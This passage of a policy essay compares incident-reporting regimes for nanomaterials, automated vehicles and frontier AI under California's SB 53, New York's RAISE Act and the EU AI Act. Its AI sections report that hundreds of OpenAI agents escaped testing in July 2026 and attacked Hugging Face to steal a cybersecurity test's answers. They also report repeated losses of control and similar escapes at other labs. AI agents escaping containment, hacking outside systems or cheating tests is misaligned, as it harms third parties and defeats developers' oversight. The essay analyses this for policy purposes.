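Even so, the register's most basic information, the list of substances on the French market, turned out to be useful. From 2020 the European Union required companies to give specific information about nanomaterials when they registered chemicals. The European Chemicals Agency expected updated registrations for about 300 substances, based on the French and Belgian registers and a catalogue of cosmetics. By late February it had received them for 36, JD Supra reported. Without the registers, the agency would have had much less reason to think that most registrations were missing. Half of the files that did arrive failed an automatic completeness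 check, but the check at least let the agency find the gaps immediately rather than seven years later.

| Scheme | Duty | Response | Main weakness | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, from 2006 | Voluntary, loose format | About a dozen submissions in two years | Hardly anyone reported | Surveyed companies, with no general duty to report |
| United States, from 2008 | Voluntary, with much persuasion | 29 companies and associations, 123 materials | About 90% of materials missing, and few data on hazards | Compulsory one-time reports from 2017 |
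| France, from 2013 | Compulsory, with leniency about content | 52,000 reports in five years | 90% of data describing the materials unusable | Reviewed the register, and the agency recommended stricter requirements |

The three countries differed in other ways, including the size of their industries and the years in which they asked for data, but the gap in the number of reports is so large that mandatory reporting must explain most of it. Mandatory reporting did not improve the quality of the French data, because companies could comply without supplying much information.

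### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American rules on automated vehicles are stricter about what companies must report. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, issued a Standing General Order to more than 100 manufacturers and operators. The agency didn't need a new law because it could already demand information when looking for safety defects.

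The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving under certain conditions. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash involving driver assistance counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the system switched itself off, or the driver took over, at the last moment.

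The original order required companies to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and to send an update ten days after learning of it. A crash was serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies also had to report monthly on less serious crashes of automated driving systems, including those that only damaged property. All companies used the same form, and a company that failed to report could be fined more than $20,000 a day.

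These reports have helped NHTSA find specific faults. In October 2024 it opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while the cars were using the company's "Full Self-Driving" system. A pedestrian died in one of the crashes. In May 2024 it had begun investigating Waymo after 22 incidents, some reported under the order and others found through public sources such as videos. Several of Waymo's cars had driven into gates, chains and other objects that a competent driver would have avoided. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because of this fault, which it had already corrected. Nobody had been hurt, and police records would probably have missed most of these collisions.

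A few detailed reports of similar crashes are enough to suggest a defect, so the investigators didn't need to know how many miles the cars had driven. But such reports aren't enough to show whether the cars are safer than human drivers, or whether one company's cars are safer than another's.

### Counting crashes without miles

The order didn't require companies to say how far their vehicles had driven, so the reports alone couldn't be used to calculate crash rates. When NHTSA published its first ten months of data in June 2022, Tesla had reported 273 crashes involving driver assistance and Honda 90. Many news reports led with Tesla's figure.

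Tesla had about 830,000 cars with such systems on American roads, while Honda said it had about six million. That is roughly 330 crashes per million cars for Tesla and 15 for Honda, so dividing by the number of cars makes Tesla look 22 times worse instead of three times worse. But this comparison isn't fair either, because Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically after many crashes, while Honda mostly had to wait for customers to complain. Tesla's drivers may also have used the system for many more miles. Nobody can tell from these figures which system was safer without also knowing the miles driven with each system on and the share of crashes each company hears about.

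Researchers also have to remove duplicate reports, because a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator may both report the same crash, and each may send updates. Companies often entered "unknown" for important details such as how badly people were hurt. They could also ask NHTSA to withhold the crash description and software version as confidential business information. Tesla routinely did so, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether two crashes had the same cause.

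Some reports were misleading or late. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, the part that revealed most about its software. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission, and in November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had submitted many crash reports several months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection.

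NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025, saying it wanted to remove unnecessary and duplicate reporting. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason to report it was that a vehicle needed towing. If a crash of an automated driving system damages nothing but property, they have to report it only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

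Five days is a sensible limit, since a report written after one day often contains little information. The damage threshold is harder to judge. It spares companies from reporting scratched bumpers, but a car that drives slowly into a chain may do less than $1,000 of damage, and a series of such collisions led to Waymo's recall. The amendments also didn't add mileage, the most useful missing item.

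### Mileage from the companies

Waymo has published its mileage voluntarily. Its own researchers used this to compare 7.1 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel with human driving. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for people driving in the same areas. Waymo's figure is based on only about four crashes. By a standard calculation, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.4, but even 1.4 is half the human rate.

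A later paper by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. That is good evidence on injuries, but it isn't enough to compare deaths, because the distance is about a fifth of what even the simplest test of a death rate requires, according to *Driving to Safety*.

Outsiders can check the crash data, which come from reports that Waymo must file by law. The company publishes a list of the crashes that researchers can match against NHTSA's data. The mileage is harder to verify because nobody publishes an independent audit of Waymo's national total, although California regulators collect mileage reports from companies that operate there. The journal's reviewers could assess the method but would not normally inspect a company's driving logs.

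The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. NHTSA has estimated that drivers do not report about 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers adjust for this, and the size of the adjustment affects how safe the cars look. Insurance claims avoid part of the problem because people who want compensation have a reason to file them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. This is a useful second source, but the mileage again came from Waymo.

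Tesla's published figures show why the type of mileage matters. The company has long compared the distance its cars travel per crash on Autopilot with the national average for all vehicles. Drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer with or without it, so the comparison makes the system look better than it is. Companies that can choose which miles to count will tend to choose those that make their systems look safer.

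### Making reports usable

A government that needs information from a whole industry should make reporting compulsory from the start. If it wants to try a voluntary scheme first, it should do as the Environmental Defense Fund proposed and set a date when compulsory rules take effect unless enough companies have reported. Britain set no such date and never adopted a general duty to report. The United States adopted its compulsory rule nine years after its voluntary programme began.

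The form should be short and strict. France would have learned more from five fields that companies had to complete properly than from a longer form they could leave half empty. A computer can reject blank fields and impossible values before accepting a report, as the European Chemicals Agency's system does. Companies also have to measure properties such as particle size in the same way, or a regulator can't compare their answers. Mark Gee of Britain's National Physical Laboratory complained in *Nanotechnologies* that poorly standardised methods had produced contradictory results for many nanomaterials, including nanosilver.

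Companies should report the denominator along with the incidents, in enough detail to match the two. For vehicles, that means miles driven, broken down by city, type of road and whether the system was on. For nanomaterials, ANSES similarly asked for the number of workers who might be exposed and the quantity that went into each type of use. Companies with no incidents should have to file too. Otherwise a regulator can't tell them apart from companies that haven't reported, and the total mileage will be too low.

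Regulators also need other records to check the reports against. The EPA used lists of products on sale to find out how much was missing, and the European Chemicals Agency used national registers. A random audit is a cheap way to check the accuracy of individual reports. If officials audited 300 of the roughly 10,000 reports that France receives each year and found no serious errors, they could rule out an error rate above about 1%, by the rule of three. If most of the 300 were unusable, they would know within a year.

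Regulators should penalize companies for failing to report an incident or reporting it falsely, not for the incident itself. Some people who responded to the British government wanted it to support companies that identify risks early, not punish them. That is reasonable, because a company that expects a fine for every crash it reports has a reason to define crashes narrowly. But a company should lose more by hiding a crash than by reporting it. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions, although losing its California permits after the crash hurt it much more.

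Finally, the law should specify who may see the data. Defra promised to keep everything confidential unless the company agreed otherwise, but received only about a dozen submissions, so secrecy alone doesn't persuade companies to report. Under a compulsory scheme, the government doesn't need to promise as much confidentiality. It can give safety agencies the full reports and publish a version with trade secrets removed, as long as an official, not the company, decides what counts as a trade secret.

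## Reporting duties on frontier AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make developers of frontier models report on their safety practices and their worst incidents. Reporting is mandatory, so these laws avoid the main mistake of the voluntary nanomaterial schemes. But California's law was already in force when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and it did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

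### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

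A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. Every three months it sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A smaller company that trains a frontier model only has to publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents.

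New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act or replace its whole text with that of California's law, but the sponsor negotiated a compromise that kept several of the bill's own provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Unlike California's law, it also lets the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law of this type, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

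The EU's AI Act covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act states the duties briefly, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

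| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What counts as an incident | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Close to California's definition | Death; serious harm to health, basic rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
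| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sees incident reports | Cal OES, which may pass them to other officials | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
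| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

The European penalties can be much larger. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum is €600 million, or 3% of sales. California's $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that can incur it. It applies only to large developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

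### From the California Report to SB 53

SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The report found "systemic opacity" in the AI industry, meaning that companies had not settled on what they should disclose and often disclosed little. It proposed that policymakers "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their models, so they would design and publish their own safety practices, and others would check them.

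The report recommended that companies be more open about where they get their data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release, and what happens once people use them. Because a company can describe its own work too favourably, it also called for independent evaluation, with a "safe harbour" to protect evaluators from legal action. It recommended protecting whistleblowers because employees may know about problems that neither the company nor an evaluator has mentioned. Even good safety policies will miss some harms. A system for reporting adverse events, like those regulators have for medicines, would reveal some of these, and existing agencies might be able to deal with them without new powers over AI.

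About three weeks after the report came out, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to put its recommendations into law, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The final law largely kept the part about publishing safety practices, but it doesn't require companies to disclose where they get their data or how people use their models.

Lawmakers weakened the checks on companies more. A large developer has to say how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any. An earlier version of the bill included independent audits. An analysis for the California Assembly lists them among the provisions that lawmakers removed, along with a lower revenue threshold and a power for the Attorney General to make rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the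 technology industry. The law has no safe harbour for outside researchers, and its new whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the attack

The adverse-event system proved the weakest part. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, in effect to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Mission Local). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and none of these triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

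SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly did not apply. Nobody had stolen the weights of OpenAI's models. The company had lost control of its agents, but this counts only if somebody dies or is physically injured. There was also no catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

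It is less clear whether OpenAI's incident was of the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Nobody has to be hurt, but the deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, not an escape, so a lawyer could have argued that this exception didn't apply. They would still have had to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that a catastrophe had become materially more likely.

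The vetoed SB 1047 had a lower threshold for reporting. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or if its controls failed critically, as long as this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed that version, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The European code also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The attack fits that description well, but the AI Act applies to models on the European market, so it is less clear whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

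SB 53 therefore requires developers to report disasters but not most near misses, although near misses are the best evidence anyone has on loss of control. A lower threshold is unlikely to overwhelm officials with trivial reports, like those of scratched bumpers that American road-safety officials stopped collecting, although that is the usual argument for a high threshold. OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and one official could read 80 short reports in a week.

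### First results

The public does not yet know how many incidents, if any, companies have reported under SB 53. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports, but it gives no count, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce yearly summaries for the legislature and the governor, and the Attorney General must summarise whistleblowers' reports. New York's law takes effect on the same day, so it has no results yet. In Europe, incident reports are confidential, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines only four months ago.

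The summaries may not contain much, because they have to be anonymous and aggregated, and only a few companies train frontier models. If Cal OES received two reports, it could hardly describe either without revealing whose it was. But details help investigators find a fault, as they did with Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. The law lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send full reports to legislators and other agencies, and policymakers will probably learn more from those than from the yearly summaries.

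The most visible results so far are the published frameworks. Large developers were already publishing these voluntarily, as the legislature noted in SB 53, but breaking one is now illegal. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI had rated this model as high-risk but did not appear to have added the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework's wording. Only the Attorney General can take such a case to court, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known so far.

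State officials have had to get most of their information about the summer's attacks in other ways. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack itself. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states asking the company for more information. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. On 16 November he sued OpenAI under unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

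Bonta alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). He says the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, a law that relies on companies to decide which incidents qualify for reporting is likely to produce even less information than the subpoenas did.

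California Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the attacks in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans (LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Two months later his administration published recommendations for wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Evidence about AI incidents therefore influenced policy within four months, but as far as outsiders can tell, very little of it came from reports under SB 53.

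### How usable the reports will be

The form for reporting an incident under SB 53 must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The form is short enough to fill in properly, which is an improvement on the French register of nanomaterials. But the company doesn't have to say which controls failed or how it discovered the problem, and without those facts officials may not notice that two companies' sandboxes failed in the same way. Cal OES could add both questions without a new law, because the statute sets only the minimum that the form must ask for.

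The frameworks will be harder to compare. A company has to describe its approach to ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, but it chooses its own thresholds. It can also replace the three-month schedule for internal risk summaries with any other "reasonable schedule". Two companies could both obey the law and still publish frameworks that don't help readers judge which company is safer.

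SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a denominator, so officials couldn't turn a count like OpenAI's 80 losses of control into a rate. A useful denominator would be the number of tests in which agents could have reached the outside world, reported with the share of those tests that the company monitored. Companies without incidents don't have to file anything.

Europe is ahead of California on verification, because the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself. California has no routine checks under SB 53, but in 2026 it passed two laws that prepare for them. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, also says that the state needs to strengthen its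 system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

California's penalties are small but mostly for the right things. A developer can be liable for hiding an incident, failing to publish a document or making a misleading statement, but not simply for having an incident.

### What reporting can and cannot reveal

These duties all address only one of the three causes of missing evidence, that companies know things they haven't shared. SB 53 should help most with models that companies use only internally. Before 2026, outsiders had little idea what companies had concluded about the risks of these models, but now at least a few state officials should receive regular summaries.

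The law does much less about research that nobody has done. It doesn't prescribe any particular test, so a company that never checks whether its model helps people make chemical weapons has no result to summarise. It also leaves out common harms spread among many victims. A million separate frauds with cloned voices would not count as a catastrophe, because the law's definition applies to each incident separately.

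No reporting law can provide data on catastrophes that haven't happened. If Cal OES announces in January that companies reported no critical safety incidents, that wouldn't be very reassuring, because the summer's attacks didn't count as critical safety incidents.

### Cost, trade secrets and security

Opponents of reporting laws often worry about small companies. Under SB 53, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a contact point, the model's release date, its languages and a few other facts that most companies would put on their website anyway. Big companies may welcome rules that burden their rivals. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), so legislators have reason to check whether any new duty would mainly hurt OpenAI's competitors.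 The existing duties are unlikely to do so because of the exemption for smaller developers.

Because of this exemption, the law Newsom signed could miss a dangerous small model, which was one of his complaints about SB 1047. The legislature acknowledged in the text that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to pass another law.

Companies also object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. In December 2025 Elon Musk's xAI challenged a different Californian law, which requires developers to reveal what data they trained their models on. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection is plausible for training data, since a rival could copy a good choice of data. It is weaker for SB 53, which doesn't ask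 for the data and lets companies redact secrets from what they publish. They have to say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The main weakness of this redaction rule is that nobody outside the company routinely checks whether the redactions were necessary.

Security is a better reason for secrecy. A report that explains how an agent got out of a sandbox could help someone else's agent do it, so it makes sense for Cal OES to keep new reports confidential. But other developers may have the same flaw, and they can't fix it if they never hear about it. A government could warn them at once and publish the details after they have had time to fix it, as software companies commonly do with security flaws.

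Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* opposes adding much to SB 53. It argues that disclosure and incident reporting leave companies free to experiment and let lawmakers base later rules on demonstrated risks. This is a good argument against dictating how companies build their models. It also supports defining incidents more broadly, because lawmakers can't respond to demonstrated risks that nobody has to report to them.

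### Companies that avoid looking for problems

The most serious objection is that reporting duties can discourage companies from looking for incidents. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring may never have anything to report. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself days earlier (KQED). New York's shorter deadline may not help. Berman and Oberfield (2025) write in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A company could therefore delay its report by taking longer to make that determination.

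The duty to follow a published framework creates a similar problem. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific one, and a cautious lawyer might conclude that the next framework should promise less. SB 53 partly protects against this by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. Readers can then see that the company has weakened a commitment, but California can't stop it from doing so.

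Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring developers to do a minimum level of monitoring, such as logging everything agents do in tests and reviewing a set share of the logs. They could also count the reporting deadline from when a company receives information that would make a reasonable person suspect an incident, such as a message from the victim.

Governments also need information from people who don't share the company's interest in staying ignorant. Under SB 53, large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for concerns and give anyone who raises one a monthly update. If a protected employee sues over retaliation and shows that speaking up contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway. These protections are strong, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late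 amendments narrowed who is eligible for them. An engineer who maintains the computing clusters might be the first to see agents sending strange traffic, but may not be eligible if preventing catastrophes isn't part of the job. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but it may be of little use to someone who reports a near miss, which may not have broken any law.

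Outside researchers can find problems that a company has missed or would prefer not to find. But a researcher who breaks the terms of service by getting a model to explain something dangerous could lose their account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour removes that threat for anyone who follows certain rules. The European code includes one for independent evaluators with access to a signatory's model. The company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they don't misuse private data, endanger the public or ignore the company's policy on disclosing flaws.

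Conditions like these address most of the usual worry that criminals will claim to be researchers, since anyone who steals data or publishes instructions for making a weapon loses the protection. California could adopt the same rules and extend them to anyone who tests a released model in good faith. These protections would not have revealed the attack on Hugging Face any sooner, because outsiders had no access to the models that carried it out. To learn about models still in testing, the state depends on the developer, its employees and any evaluators the developer has given access.

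## Sunset clauses and moratoria on rules

The reporting laws in California, New York and Europe stay in force until somebody changes them. Legislators who are less sure of a rule can give it an end date, so that their successors have to reconsider it. They can also forbid new rules until a set date, on the theory that everyone will know more by then. Both approaches depend on somebody using the time to learn about the risks.

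### How an end date is meant to force learning

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it. Before then, someone is supposed to review how well the law has worked, and lawmakers are supposed to decide whether to renew it, change it or let it expire. The clause means that the law's supporters have to get a renewal through a busy legislature to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to get a repeal through to end it.

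Under a sunset clause, whoever wants a measure to continue has to get it extended. If a reporting duty will lapse in 2030, companies that dislike it can get rid of it by stalling, and they have little reason to help with the review. Those companies have to seek the extension themselves when the measure due to lapse is a moratorium on rules. But the end of a moratorium changes less, because it only restores officials' power to make rules, which they may need years to use.

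The review also needs data, and lawmakers have to fund its collection from the start, because an evaluator who arrives six months before the deadline can't reconstruct five years of accidents that nobody recorded. The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, who has compared temporary laws in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands, distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation. An experimental law applies for a limited time to some people or places, and evaluators compare them with everyone else before lawmakers decide whether to extend it. A sunset clause on a law that covers the whole country allows no such comparison. Ranchordás thinks legislators should use both devices more, but warns that they often add a sunset clause just to get a disputed bill passed.

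### What happened at past expiry dates

Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 35 other states soon followed. The political scientist Richard Kearney found that a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990. The reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few agencies.

Texas, which kept its sunset system, is an example of what a well-staffed one can do. A commission made up mostly of legislators reviews each agency before a set date, when the agency closes unless the legislature votes to continue it. By the commission's own count, the state has abolished or merged more than 90 agencies since 1977, and lawmakers have enacted about 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. That is a high rate, but commissioners who sit in the legislature presumably avoid recommending changes it would reject.

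The Texas default can also be dangerous. In 2017 the state medical board came close to shutting down, though no one had proposed that Texas stop licensing doctors. Politicians were using the board's renewal as leverage in a fight about which toilets transgender people could use, and the governor had to call a special session to save it.

Congress used sunset clauses in the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of its provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date, which it later postponed several times. The National Security Agency was using one of those two to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public did not know this, and many members of the House who voted for an extension in 2011 had not seen the classified description of the programme.

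Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked details of the programme in 2013. The next year an independent oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the provision came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date helped by forcing a vote, but earlier votes had changed little because legislators lacked the evidence. The remaining temporary powers lapsed in 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on a new version.

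Another security law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a long-term renewal has been held up partly by political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. Those objections have little to do with how well the law works.

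### The spaceflight "learning period"

The longest American test of a moratorium on rules concerns passengers on private spacecraft. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing most rules for the safety of people on board. The ban was meant to last eight years so that companies could first develop their vehicles and gain experience. The FAA could still make rules to protect the public on the ground, set basic requirements for crews and training, and require companies to tell passengers in writing what the risks were and that the government had not certified the vehicle.

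The FAA could still propose a rule during the moratorium if a design feature or operating practice had seriously injured or killed someone on board, or had contributed to an unplanned event that put them at high risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), the only event to qualify has been the 2014 crash of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed one crew member and injured another. The FAA did not issue a rule afterwards, and the accident investigators did not recommend one.

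The moratorium's first eight years produced almost no experience. After a private craft, SpaceShipOne, reached space in 2004, no company carried people there again until 2018. The moratorium was due to end in 2012, but Congress extended it to 2015 and then to October 2023. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* (2023) describes the next extension, which Congress included in that autumn's stopgap budget. Further extensions moved the date to March 2024, May 2024 and then 1 January 2025. In December 2024 Congress used the annual defence bill to move it to 1 January 2028, the date the FAA's *Human Space Flight* still gives.

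Flights eventually became more frequent. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted six American commercial space operations with people on board from 2018 to 2020 and 32 from 2021 to 2023. By May 2025 the total since 2004 was 51. No passenger had died, and the 2014 crash was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital launches.

Thirty-six launches are too few to show how safe the vehicles are. One failure in 36 is a rate of 2.8%, but by a standard calculation the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14%. NASA requires spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have an estimated chance of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270. To show from flight records alone that they met that standard, companies would need about 800 flights in a row without a loss, which would take 67 years at the 2023 rate of 12 a year. Regulators could not realistically wait for a statistical record, so anything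 they learned would have to come from engineering data and near misses.

Companies are least willing to share those data. In an independent review requested by Congress and published in April 2023, the RAND Corporation noted that companies may withhold lessons from mishaps for fear of helping competitors, and that this could inhibit both voluntary standards and voluntary safety reporting. If each company learns separately, a learning period does little to inform the regulator or help new companies avoid mistakes others have already made.

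Congress did not try to attach a review to the deadline until 2015, 11 years after it imposed the moratorium. It then required the FAA to report on the industry's progress towards voluntary standards, on measures of its readiness for regulation, and on what a new safety system should contain. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2024) explains that reports to Congress identified several "readiness indicators". But in March 2024 the Congressional Research Service was still referring to "the absence of measurable metrics" for judging the industry's readiness. Without a threshold for readiness, nobody could show that the learning period had achieved its purpose, and its supporters could always ask for more time.

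Most experts thought the moratorium should end. RAND recommended letting it expire on schedule in October 2023, and the FAA told Congress that September that it and the industry were ready to move to a new safety system. Major industry groups disagreed and wanted to wait until companies had more shared safety knowledge and had made more progress on their own standards. Some people also doubted whether the FAA knew enough to write good rules, and GAO found that the agency was having trouble hiring staff. These concerns are reasonable, but another extension neither requires companies to share safety knowledge nor gives the FAA money to hire staff.

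The FAA can't start proposing rules until January 2028, and final rules will take longer. The agency had expected to need about five years from April 2023, when it set up a committee with the industry to advise on them. The committee had 18 months to report, which left three and a half years of work. If that work can't begin until January 2028, final rules will arrive in the middle of 2031, more than 26 years after Congress imposed the moratorium.

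In this case the default favoured people who wanted regulation. The FAA would have regained its power if Congress had done nothing, but the industry needed only a short provision in a bill that Congress had to pass anyway. Congress received the evidence it had asked for, late but before the decision, and then did what the industry wanted.

The policy on private spaceflight may still have been right. Spaceflight companies have a strong incentive not to kill their customers, and the few passengers know the risks. Most of the people whom AI might harm haven't agreed to the risk, so the record of private spaceflight only weakly supports a similar policy on AI.

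### Attempts to freeze state AI laws

In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use preemption to impose a ten-year moratorium on state laws that would "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. A late compromise cut it to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

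Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language by November. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

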